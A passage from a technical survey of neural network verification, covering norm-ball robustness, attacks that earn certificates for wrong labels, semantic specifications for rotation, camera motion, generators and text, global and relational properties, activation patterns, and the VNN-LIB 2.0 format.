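Yang and colleagues went on to prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. Let 2r be the smallest distance between classes, and classify each image by the class of its nearest example. At an example of class y, the distance to class y is 0 and the distance to any other class is at least 2r. Moving the image by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r. The distance to class y therefore stays below r, every other distance stays above r, and the label cannot change. For the MNIST training set r is about 0.37, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 0.11, or 27/255.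 The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is to learn robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

The two sets of results are compatible. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets, and acknowledged that this does not establish what is true of the underlying distribution. Tramèr and colleagues made images that are not in the dataset and perhaps never would be, because MNIST's digits are all centred and straightened. Yang and colleagues' classifier would do badly on such images, because it gives every image within 0.37 of a training image the same label as that training image, whatever a person might draw within that distance. Class separation shows that a set of specifications is consistent, but not that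 each one requires the correct label.

The strength of this objection depends on the radius. On MNIST it clearly holds at 0.3 and 0.4, and at 0.4 the consistency also fails, since twice 0.4 exceeds 0.737. Tramèr and colleagues give no examples of changed labels at 0.1. For CIFAR-10 they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. Those changes are three to four times 8/255, the larger customary radius, and no one has shown that the objection applies to proofs at 2/255 or 8/255.

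Choosing the radius more carefully can't fully remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance measure that would always place images with the same label closer to x than images with a different one. Such a measure would allow perfect classification by comparing each new image with labelled examples, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task. With any simpler distance, a ball small enough to exclude wrong labels will sometimes also exclude harmless changes, as the shifted digit illustrates.

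### Certificates for wrong answers

A classifier that checks each new input issues a certificate when it can prove that it gives the same label to every image within ε of that input. Users may take the certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents an attack that exploits this belief.

Like PGD, their attack follows the network's gradient, but it puts no limit on the size of the change. It penalises changes that are rough, that shift the average colour, or that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting change looks like soft shading across the picture. The attack also rewards images that would earn a certificate, which pushes the altered image well past the class boundary, into a region where all its neighbours share the same wrong label. The certificate is then technically correct, because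 the altered image has no differently labelled neighbour within ε. The original image lies much further away than ε.

Ghiasi and colleagues tried the attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained so that interval bounds can certify them. The table gives averages calculated from the error rates they report.

| Radius and networks | Natural images: right label, certified | Attack images: wrong label, certified |
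|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255, eight large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255, nine small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255, eight large | 29% | 33% |

In each row an altered image was more likely to get a certificate for a wrong label than a natural image was to get one for the right label. (Their text gives the attack's success at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which contradicts their own table. At 8/255 the two agree that the attack images did better.)

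The attack also worked on randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and computes a certified Euclidean radius from the margin of the vote. On CIFAR-10, the altered images received larger radii than natural images at all four noise levels, averaging 0.65 against 0.47 at the second-highest level. On ImageNet, the altered images received clearly smaller radii at two of the three noise levels, so the attack did not always produce a large radius.

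Certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius gives a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, so an attacker doesn't need to search any closer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%.

This objection largely does not apply to benchmarks, because certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly, and those images come from a known source. It still applies to a benchmark that takes the network's own label as the required one, following the definition that Bastani and colleagues used, and to any system that shows users certificates as evidence that an answer is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates are mathematically valid and reject only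 their use as evidence of correctness.

### Norm balls as a test of algorithms

The remaining replies defend norm balls as test problems for verifiers, regardless of what they show about networks. Alberti and colleagues make one such defense, although they want the field to move on from norm balls. They note that local robustness stays "applicable and well-defined" for images and texts, where a full specification is often unattainable. Developers of verifiers need problems to run their tools on in the meantime, and norm balls provide a common set with definite answers.

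Goodfellow and his co-authors had a similar aim in 2014. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's group meant the norm ball as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences trained directly on the norm-ball measure, but the robustness they gained did not extend to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still defends research on small changes as basic science that may later bear on security.

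Verification has a better chance of such a transfer, because only the algorithm has to carry over, not the trained network. Albarghouthi gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, a property that applies when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and the speeds of the two aircraft lie in given ranges. These conditions form a box, so a verifier that starts from intervals can use them just as it uses a norm ball. Researchers have also applied the robustness template itself to control, as in the 2025 work on gliding drones.

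Verification began with controllers, as Cordeiro and colleagues recall, so at least some of its methods passed from control to image robustness, though supporters sometimes credit image robustness with producing the methods that control problems now use. The two kinds of problem also have differently shaped input boxes. A collision-avoidance property has five inputs, some with very wide ranges, while an MNIST ball has 784 inputs with narrow ranges. Splitting the input ranges is practical for five inputs but infeasible for 784, so the faster verifier on one kind of problem may well be the slower on the other.

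Other properties need new mathematics. Qin and colleagues wanted to verify that a network never predicts that a pendulum will gain energy. Energy depends on the square of the pendulum's speed, so they had to develop a way to bound quadratic conditions. Albarghouthi considers it unclear whether verification will work for rotated images or malware detection.

The criticism that the field chose its specifications for tractability is therefore mostly right, and the norm ball's first users would hardly dispute it. How much this matters depends on how the specifications are used. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, a network can satisfy the specification only by misreading some digits that people read easily, so a proof that it does is poor evidence that the network is good. The same instance still has a correct answer, so it can be used to compare how quickly two verifiers find it.

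## Specifying changes that mean something

A norm ball leaves out a slightly brighter photograph and a digit moved by one pixel, but a specification can describe such changes directly. The usual method is to write the change as a function g that takes a few numbers z, such as an angle or a brightness, and returns the altered image. Putting g in front of the classifier f gives a larger network with z as its input, and the property becomes

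for every z in a small box, f(g(z)) gives the correct label.

This has the same form as any other verification problem, so ordinary verifiers can work on it. It may even be easier than a norm ball, because there are only a handful of inputs to split. The hard part is getting g right, because a proof covers only the images that g produces, which may not be the ones that matter.

### Brightness, contrast and small shifts

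Changing an image's contrast by a factor c and its brightness by an amount b turns each pixel xᵢ into c·xᵢ + b. For a fixed image, this is linear in c and b, so one extra layer with two inputs can compute it. The layer's weights for c are the pixels of the image, and its weights for b are all 1. If c lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.05 and 0.05, the specification for an MNIST digit needs four bounds on the inputs instead of 1,568. Because the image is now stored in the weights rather than the specification, each test image needs its own network file.

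A verifier can lose the advantage by bounding each pixel separately. For example, a unit in the classifier's first layer might have 784 weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. With c fixed at 1, brightening every pixel by 0.05 leaves the unit's sum unchanged because the weights cancel. But a verifier that first computes an interval for each pixel gets [xᵢ − 0.05, xᵢ + 0.05], which is the norm ball of radius 0.05 again, and must allow the sum to change by up to 3.92 in either direction. Multiplying the extra layer into the classifier's first layer before computing any bounds avoids this loss, as does propagating linear expressions in c and b.

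Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs per pixel can clip them to this range, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals 0 when v is below 0, v when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. This is a nuisance on MNIST, where most pixels are black, because allowing brightness to change in either direction puts each black pixel right at the kink at 0.

Small sideways shifts are just as simple. Interpolation, the rule for filling in values between pixels, usually averages neighbouring pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Shifting an image by a fraction v of a pixel then gives (1 − v) times the original plus v times the image shifted by a whole pixel. At v = 0.5, the soft-edged stroke 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25. One linear layer with the single input v therefore covers every shift from zero to one pixel. No norm ball small enough to be usable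 contains the whole-pixel shift.

For these changes g is exact, and a proof covers every setting in the box for one image. We must still assume that the formula matches the world. For example, a formula that dims the whole scene evenly may match the effect of a passing cloud, but it does not match a shadow.

### Rotation

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), they describe a rotation by finding, for each pixel of the rotated image, the point of the original that lands there and interpolating its value.

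After a rotation of 5 degrees, a pixel ten places to one side of the centre takes its value from the point (9.96, −0.87) of the original image, measured from the centre. That point lies between four pixels, and the new value is their weighted average, with weights of about 84%, 12%, 3% and 0.5%. As the angle changes, the weights vary as products of sines and cosines, and the set of four pixels occasionally changes too. No linear layer can compute the new value exactly from the angle, so a verifier needs bounds on it.

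Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra and colleagues introduced in 2020, bounds each operation in the formula separately, and the looseness accumulates. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues had introduced the year before, treats each pixel's value as a single curve in the angle θ and encloses the curve between two straight lines. For the lower line it works in three steps:

1. Sample some angles, and find the line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them while lying as close as possible on average.
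2. Compute a constant L that limits how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle.
3. Cut the range of angles into short pieces. In a piece of width w, the gap is never smaller than its value in the middle minus L·w/2. Where this could be negative, the curve might dip below the line, so lower the line by the worst possible dip.

If L is 0.5 per degree and the pieces are 0.01 degrees wide, the last step lowers the line by at most 0.0025 more than necessary. All the pixels' lines depend on the same θ, so the verifier still accounts for how the pixel values change together.

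Cohen and colleagues kept this scheme but replaced the slow parts, a linear-programming solver and a repeated search, with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, adds the transformation to the network as a first layer. They compared it with DeepG on 100 test images per network, and in these three cases the two tools proved the same share:

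| Images and change | Correct when unaltered | Proved | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift up to one pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. The share of correctly classified digits with a proof is more informative than the speed-up. On the first network, every such digit had a proof covering all angles up to 30 degrees.

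That result depended on splitting the range of angles into 1-degree intervals and verifying each separately. With 6-degree intervals, both tools proved only 86%. The network was the same, so the missing 12% reflected loose bounds, not classifier errors.

Plain interval bounds need much finer cuts. According to *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), these bounds do not depend on the angle, so a verifier can propagate them very quickly through many pieces. Cohen and colleagues tested FGV, a fast tool of this kind, on the CIFAR-10 network in the table. It stalled at 23% even when the pieces shrank to two millionths of a degree. On another CIFAR-10 network, which had been trained using a method designed for FGV, both tools proved about 63%. A benchmark that includes only specially trained networks would hide most of the difference between the tools.

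The method also applies to somewhat larger images. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18 of 100 images. The network came from the 2024 competition and had not been trained to withstand rotation.

These proofs apply to resampled images. The interpolation formula treats everything outside the original frame as zero, so a rotated photograph has black corners where a tilted camera would record more of the scene. This hardly affects MNIST digits, because their background is already black. The range of angles also needs as much thought as a radius does, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

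### Camera motion

When a camera moves forward, how the picture changes depends on each object's distance, so the picture alone is not enough to define g. The MetaRoom benchmark takes the distances from a dense point cloud, a set of coloured points that records an indoor scene in three dimensions. Software projects the points onto the image plane of a virtual camera, and where several points fall on one pixel, it keeps the nearest. The classifiers assign each picture of 32 by 56 pixels to one of 20 kinds of object.

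In the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the camera either moves along one axis or turns about another, by amounts such as 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. If the picture spans 60 degrees, each pixel covers about one degree, and the turn shifts the scene by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel. A robot's camera shakes far more than this whenever the robot moves.

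The projection method may be part of the reason. Each pixel shows the colour of one point, so its colour jumps when another point takes that point's place. The pixel's interval must then span both colours, however small the motion was, and larger motions make more pixels jump.

The competition version also leaves out the camera's motion. The research behind MetaRoom used a single number for the camera's position. For VNN-COMP, the proposers computed the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the motion and made a box of these ranges. This replaces one input with 5,376, counting three colour values per pixel. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also describes this simplification.

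Suppose that two pixels on either side of an edge both turn from dark to light as the camera moves. The motion produces only dark with dark, light with light, or one intermediate pair if the pixels change at different moments. The box also contains every other combination and every shade in between. A proof over the box covers the motion, provided that the ranges include every value that occurs. A counterexample is much less useful, because it may be a picture that the camera could not take from any position. Any verifier that accepts norm balls can use the box, but the box loses the one-dimensional structure that made camera motion different from a norm ball.

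### Learned generators

Nobody has a formula for snow on a street sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a g that is itself a neural network. Their generator G takes an image x and a latent code, a short list of numbers that controls how the image changes, and returns an altered image. The set of altered images to verify is

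S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where μ(x) is the average code for x and σ(x) its spread, both computed by further networks. The verifier joins G to the classifier and searches over z. Because σ(x) rescales the box, the same δ can mean a lot of snow for one image and little for another, and values of δ for two different generators are not comparable.

Generators also posed a technical problem. Most end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but most verifiers were built for functions made of straight pieces. Wu and colleagues enclose the curve in a region with straight sides and try to prove the property for that larger region. If they find a counterexample, they run it through the real network. If the network handles it correctly, the counterexample was an artefact of the enclosure, so they tighten the region around that point and try again.

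The larger question is whether S(x) contains the images that people care about. Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about generators of this type. It states that if the generator is trained well enough, then for a real pair of clean and altered images, there is, with high probability, a code of limited size whose output lies within a small distance β of the altered image. This leaves out some real images, and the rest need only be near an image that the verifier has checked, so the classifier could label the generated image correctly and the real one wrongly. Ruling this out would require a further proof for a ball of radius β around every generated image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions may also fail in practice, and recommends that people check both the changes a generator has captured and the counterexamples.

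Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is useful because someone can inspect the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, so a flaw in the generator can go unnoticed. A generator that never draws heavy snow makes the property easier to prove, and one that ignored z and returned every image unchanged would make it trivial.

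Comparisons of precision need the same caution. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses a generator even for rotations and shifts of MNIST digits, and reports pixel ranges about 40% narrower than DeepG's. DeepG's ranges are guaranteed to contain every rotated image, so the narrower ranges are an improvement only if the generator can also produce every rotated image.

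Several competition benchmarks use generators. One, dist_shift, joins a generator to an MNIST classifier. Its name stands for "real-world distribution shifts", but it models shear, which slants the digit. Shear has an exact formula, and Cohen and colleagues verify it the same way as rotation. The benchmark therefore reasonably tests whether a verifier can handle a generator with sigmoids, but it is weak evidence about shifts that have no formula. It was already part of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), with the same description.

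In another, cGAN, the generator stands in for a camera. It receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the picture and estimates the distance. The specification confines all five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay in a slightly wider range around the requested distance. (The LinearizeNN benchmark likewise puts a generator in front of a controller for taxiing aircraft.)

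A proof for cGAN shows that the generator and discriminator agree. It uses no photographs, so the property can hold even if the generator produces an image of a car at 20 metres when given a distance of 10, as long as the discriminator outputs 10 metres for that image. A counterexample is also ambiguous, since either network may be wrong.

### Text

An image can be changed slightly by brightening a pixel, but words have no equivalent small change. Verification therefore has to work on the embedding that a language system makes from each sentence, a list of numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The safeNLP benchmark follows the method in *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) and has two applications. One is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which recent EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully.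 The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot's bad advice could do harm.

The proposers start with a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produce variations by altering characters and words and by asking Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase it. They embed all the versions as points in 30 dimensions and take the smallest box that contains them. The specification requires the classifier to put every point of the box in the positive class. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The much larger model that computes the embeddings is outside the proof. (Ladner and colleagues describe two classifiers, one for each application, but their statistics list only one.)

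Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from paraphrases were easier to verify than norm balls around single sentences and more likely to contain new sentences of the same kind. The boxes' size and shape both contributed to the improvement. Smaller norm balls were easier to verify than larger ones but contained fewer unseen sentences.

Even a well-built box consists almost entirely of points that no sentence maps to. Its corners can also be far from the sentences it was built around. If two paraphrases sit at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them includes (0, 1), where a sentence with a very different meaning may lie. The smallest convex shape around the points would exclude that corner, but computing it in this many dimensions is infeasible, so Casadio and colleagues rotate the box to fit the points more closely.

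The paraphrases can be wrong. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the speaker is human. If the embedding of that sentence lies in the box, a proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. The same problem occurs with images when a norm ball contains another digit, but it is harder to spot in text because nobody can turn a point in the box back into words. Besides the share of boxes proved, Casadio and colleagues recommend publishing two figures that the competition's scores omit: how often new paraphrases fall inside the proved boxes, and how often sentences of the wrong class do.

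### The embedding gap

The problem with text is an instance of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between a statement about vectors and a statement about the things they represent. The gap arises even in very simple data, such as an input x that can be "Yes" or "No", coded as 0 and 1. Requiring x to equal one of the two values makes the verifier check each case separately, which becomes slow as the number of options grows, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at x = 0.97, which represents neither "Yes" nor "No".

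Cordeiro and colleagues split the claim that a whole system is safe into three parts:

1. The network satisfies a property of vectors.
2. Any network with that property, once connected to the code that turns things into vectors and back, satisfies a requirement about the things themselves.
3. Any component that satisfies this requirement makes the whole program safe.

A verifier proves only the first part. For brightness, the second part follows by algebra. For rotation, it follows from DeepG's bounds, provided the requirement is about resampled images. For MetaRoom, it depends on how accurately the point cloud and the pixel ranges represent the room. For a learned generator, the best available support is probabilistic, and for text, the only support is often whatever paraphrases someone has collected.

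The 2026 competition results show how lopsided progress on these parts has been. On the four benchmarks below, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote largely with an AI coding tool, reached the same totals, which no other entrant exceeded without wrong answers:

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
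| MetaRoom | 5,376 pixel values | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| dist_shift | latent code | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN | distance and 4 others | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 30 embedding values | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Only 2 of 1,273 instances remained undecided, so the first part is nearly solved at the sizes and radii the proposers chose. Researchers would probably learn more from a harder version of MetaRoom with realistic motions than from another year with the current one. cGAN separates the tools best. NNV, for example, found 11 of cGAN's counterexamples. It proved none of the properties, even though only five inputs vary, because the networks have up to 68 million parameters.

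SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, found all 662 safeNLP counterexamples with PGD, so they were not hard to find. They show that the classifier fails somewhere in 61% of the boxes, even though its training included PGD attacks inside such boxes. But they do not show that it would misclassify even one actual sentence. A person can display each of the eight dist_shift counterexamples and judge whether it is still a readable digit, whereas for safeNLP a verifier can return only a list of 30 numbers.

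## Properties over all inputs and between inputs

Every specification described so far starts from something a person collected, such as a test image or a few paraphrases, and a proof covers only inputs near that item. A global property, by contrast, has to hold over the whole input space. A relational property compares a network's outputs on two or more inputs, or the outputs of two or more networks. Many properties are both global and relational. Cordeiro and colleagues call global properties hyper-properties, though elsewhere in computer science that term means a property of several runs of a program taken together.

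### Why robustness cannot hold everywhere

The obvious way to extend local robustness is to drop the test image and require the same label for every pair of nearby inputs:

for every x and x′ in [0, 1]ᵈ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, x and x′ get the same label.

No useful classifier can satisfy this property, because only a classifier that gives every input the same label does. If an image classified as a 3 is faded into one classified as a 5 in ten equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any step. The label must change between two consecutive images, and that pair violates the property at ε = 0.1. The same argument holds for any smaller ε, with more steps.

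Local robustness concerns only balls around chosen images, which may all lie away from the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. A global version covers all inputs, so it has to make an exception for those near the boundary.

Leino and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the classifier should be allowed to abstain. Writing F(x) for its answer and ⊥ for an abstention, the property becomes

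for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥.

A strip where the classifier abstains must then separate any two labels. A Lipschitz constant is enough to build such a classifier. Suppose the difference between any two scores changes by at most K per unit of distance. The classifier answers i only if score i beats every other score by more than Kε/2, and otherwise abstains. If x got label i and a point x′ within ε of x got a different label j, the difference between scores i and j would be above Kε/2 at x and below −Kε/2 at x′. It would change by more than Kε, which contradicts the bound K. The property therefore holds by construction, and only the bound K needs a proof.

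For example, if a two-class network has a single input x between 0 and 1 and a score difference of 10x − 5, the boundary is at 0.5 and K is 10. At ε = 0.1, the classifier abstains from 0.45 to 0.55. If the best provable bound were K = 40, the classifier would have to abstain from 0.3 to 0.7. A classifier that always abstains satisfies the property, so the result means little without the share of test inputs that get a correct answer.

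Athavale and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary labels and require robustness only where the network is confident:

for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, x and x′ get the same label.

Here conf(x) can be the highest softmax probability. In the example, x must be more than 0.1 from the boundary, so the score difference must exceed 1 and the confidence must exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The property therefore holds for κ = 0.75 and fails for κ = 0.70.

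Softmax is awkward for verifiers, but a linear condition on the scores can replace it. If one label has a probability above κ, every other label has less than 1 − κ, so the top score beats each of the others by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). A verifier that proves robustness for all inputs with such a lead has therefore also proved it for all inputs with confidence above κ. The reverse does not hold when there are more than two labels, because several labels can each trail by that much and still have a large combined probability.

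Somebody still has to choose κ. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024) turned the question round and looked for the smallest globally robust bound:

the smallest δ such that every x whose label leads by at least δ keeps that label at every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

In the example, this bound is 1, setting aside how ties are treated. A counterexample with a lead of 0.8 shows that the bound is above 0.8, and a proof for leads of 1.5 shows that it is at most 1.5, so even an unfinished search gives a range for the bound.

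Confidence and lead both depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the example does not change any label, but it raises the bound from 1 to 2 and the necessary confidence from 0.73 to 0.88, so a smaller bound alone is not evidence that a network is more robust.

The main advantage of a global proof is that it covers new inputs, which a norm-ball proof almost never does. But almost all of an image classifier's input space is noise, so a network can fail on a pair of images that no camera would produce. Cordeiro and colleagues object to requiring particular behaviour on inputs that never occur, and their objection is much stronger for global properties than for small balls. Global properties make most sense for networks with a few measured inputs, where most combinations of values can occur.

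### Two copies of one network

Monotonicity is the simplest relational property. It requires that increasing an input never lowers the output:

for every x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

*NN4SysBench*, a benchmark suite drawn from networks used in computer systems, lists monotonicity as a characteristic specification of these networks. One of its examples is the learned index, a network that predicts where a database has stored a key. If the database stores its keys in ascending order, the network should never predict an earlier position for a larger key.

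The property involves two runs of the network, but most verifiers expect one. The standard solution is to put two copies of the network side by side in one file, so that the combined network takes x and x′ and returns both outputs. A format that allows only an interval for each input cannot express x ≤ x′. The inputs can instead be x and an increase d ≥ 0, with an added first layer that computes x′ = x + d. A final layer subtracts f(x′) from f(x). The verifier then has an ordinary query, which is whether the single output can be positive when x and d are in given intervals.

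The query must ask whether the output can be positive. If it asks whether the output can be zero or more, d = 0 is a counterexample for every network, monotonic or not. The negated property therefore needs a strict inequality, which not every tool accepts. For example, the parser of Agate, a new entrant in 2026, did not accept one. Asking for a violation of at least 0.001 avoids the problem but slightly weakens the property.

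The network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, is monotonic because it rises with slope 2 up to x = 1 and with slope 1 after that. Interval bounds put the first ReLU in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], which gives [−1, 4] for the output of each copy and [−5, 5] for f(x) − f(x′). These bounds don't prove monotonicity, and splitting the inputs doesn't help enough. In any piece that includes cases where x = x′, however small, the separate ranges of the two copies overlap, so the verifier can't rule out a positive difference.

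Comparing the copies unit by unit immediately shows that the output never falls when the input rises. If the input rises by d, the first ReLU rises by exactly d because it is always active, and the second rises by an amount between 0 and d. The output therefore rises by at least 2d − d = d.

This argument depends on knowing that the two copies have the same weights. A merged file contains only two sets of units, so a verifier would have to work out which units correspond. Roy and colleagues give this as one reason to stop merging networks, because it prevents a solver from sharing bounds between the copies. They also object that nobody deploys the merged file.

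Copying the network makes verification harder even with good bounds. Two copies of an ACAS Xu aircraft network have 10 inputs instead of 5 and 600 ReLUs instead of 300, which squares the number of combinations of active and inactive units. Two copies of an MNIST classifier have 1,568 inputs. If the property is also global, the verifier can't rely on a small input box to fix most ReLUs as active or inactive in advance.

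Equivalence compares two different networks on the same input:

for every x, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

Developers might want to prove that two networks are equivalent after retraining a network or storing its weights with fewer digits. Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish equivalence of output values from equivalence of predicted classes, and either can be local or global. The combined network needs only one set of inputs, but bounding its two halves separately still gives loose bounds. For example, if rounding changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.5 and the input lies in [0, 1], the weight times the input changes by at most 0.02. The separate ranges, [0, 0.52] and [0, 0.5], allow a difference of up to 0.52. An equivalence proof shows only that the new network behaves like the old one, so it doesn't rule out mistakes the old network already made.

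### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues extended specifications beyond norm balls by describing a class through the network's own hidden units. A neural activation pattern is a list of ReLUs that must be active and a list that must be inactive. The remaining units may do either. The property for the digit 0 is then

every input that follows the pattern for 0 gets the label 0.

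To find the pattern, they run the training images of zeros through the network and count how often each unit is active. A unit goes on the active list if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and on the inactive list if it is active for at most 1 − δ. At δ = 1, the pattern contains only units that are active for all the images or inactive for all of them. A lower δ adds units, so fewer images match the whole pattern. The table shows the totals of their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

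| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

These counts don't require a verifier. Geng and colleagues used Marabou for the separate step of proving that every input following a pattern gets the right label. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of the test images, whereas the verified balls around training images covered none. They also combined the two approaches by requiring robustness only for inputs that are in a ball and follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, this allowed proofs for radii up to ten times larger.

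Patterns found by counting include many units that the proof does not need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove units one at a time and keep each removal if Marabou can still prove the property. Every removal can only enlarge the region that the pattern covers. They illustrate the effect on head-on encounters in ACAS Xu, using the region where the advice is "weak left":

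| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Norm balls around three points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns for the three points and their surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same approach after removing unneeded units | 32.43% |

The last two patterns were fitted to the same region used to measure their coverage, so those figures don't show how well the patterns extend to unseen data. Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so the 2024 paper uses adversarial examples to estimate which units matter, without a proof.

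The main objection is that the network helps define its own correctness. If a hidden unit were active exactly when the network answers 0, a pattern containing that unit would make the property true however often the network was wrong. Real patterns are less extreme but work similarly. Adversarial examples often activate different units from normal images, so they do not follow the pattern, and the specification excludes them even though the network errs on them. Geng and colleagues consider this exclusion an advantage because it focuses the proof on valid inputs. The exclusion also explains why the radii could grow tenfold without any change to the network.

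In one of their examples, a test image labeled 7 follows the verified pattern for 1. They present it as evidence that the dataset is imperfect, which may be right for that image. But if the label is correct, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies the image, and the pattern can't be used to determine whether the label is correct.

They reply that writing a specification for digits by hand would be as hard as programming the classifier directly, so the specification has to come from somewhere else. That is fair, but the proof is still not evidence of accuracy. Checking whether a new image follows a pattern requires running the network, which already gives the label. The reason to trust that label is statistical, since at δ = 0.99 only 24 of the 7,839 matches were with the wrong digit. The proof also rules out a different label for any other input that follows the same pattern.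 Retraining the network changes the pattern, so a pattern cannot serve as a fixed requirement for competing networks, but it can still make a good test problem for verifiers.

### What VNN-LIB can express

A pattern constrains hidden units, monotonicity compares two runs of a network, and equivalence compares two networks. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) proposed VNN-LIB 1.0 as a common format in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, but it cannot express any of these properties directly. It assumes a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor (arrays of numbers), and its variables refer only to those tensors. Alberti and colleagues describe its conditions as linear constraints on these variables. Researchers writing relational benchmarks had to merge the networks into one first.

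The developers of version 2.0 asked for comments in July 2025 and announced its release on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. A specification now declares its networks by name before stating any conditions. Leaving out the opening line that gives the version, the monotonicity query for the small network above is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
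(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= U[0] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line declares that f and g are the same model file, so the verifier can apply results about one to the other. Networks with the same structure but different weights use "isomorphic-to" instead. A network may have several inputs and outputs, and a "declare-hidden" line names values inside it, which is necessary for specifying an activation pattern.

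Every variable also has a numeric type. In this query, the type "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues would prefer verifiers to reason soundly about rounded arithmetic, but they chose to let existing tools take part as long as whoever writes the query explicitly accepts the risk.

The verifier matches declared inputs to those in the model file by order, not name, so if a benchmark author swaps two inputs of the same shape and type, the query is still valid but specifies the wrong property. Isomorphic networks may use different numeric types, but both sides of a comparison must have the same type. To compare a network with a version that outputs lower-precision numbers, the author therefore has to declare everything as "real", which gives up any guarantee about rounding.

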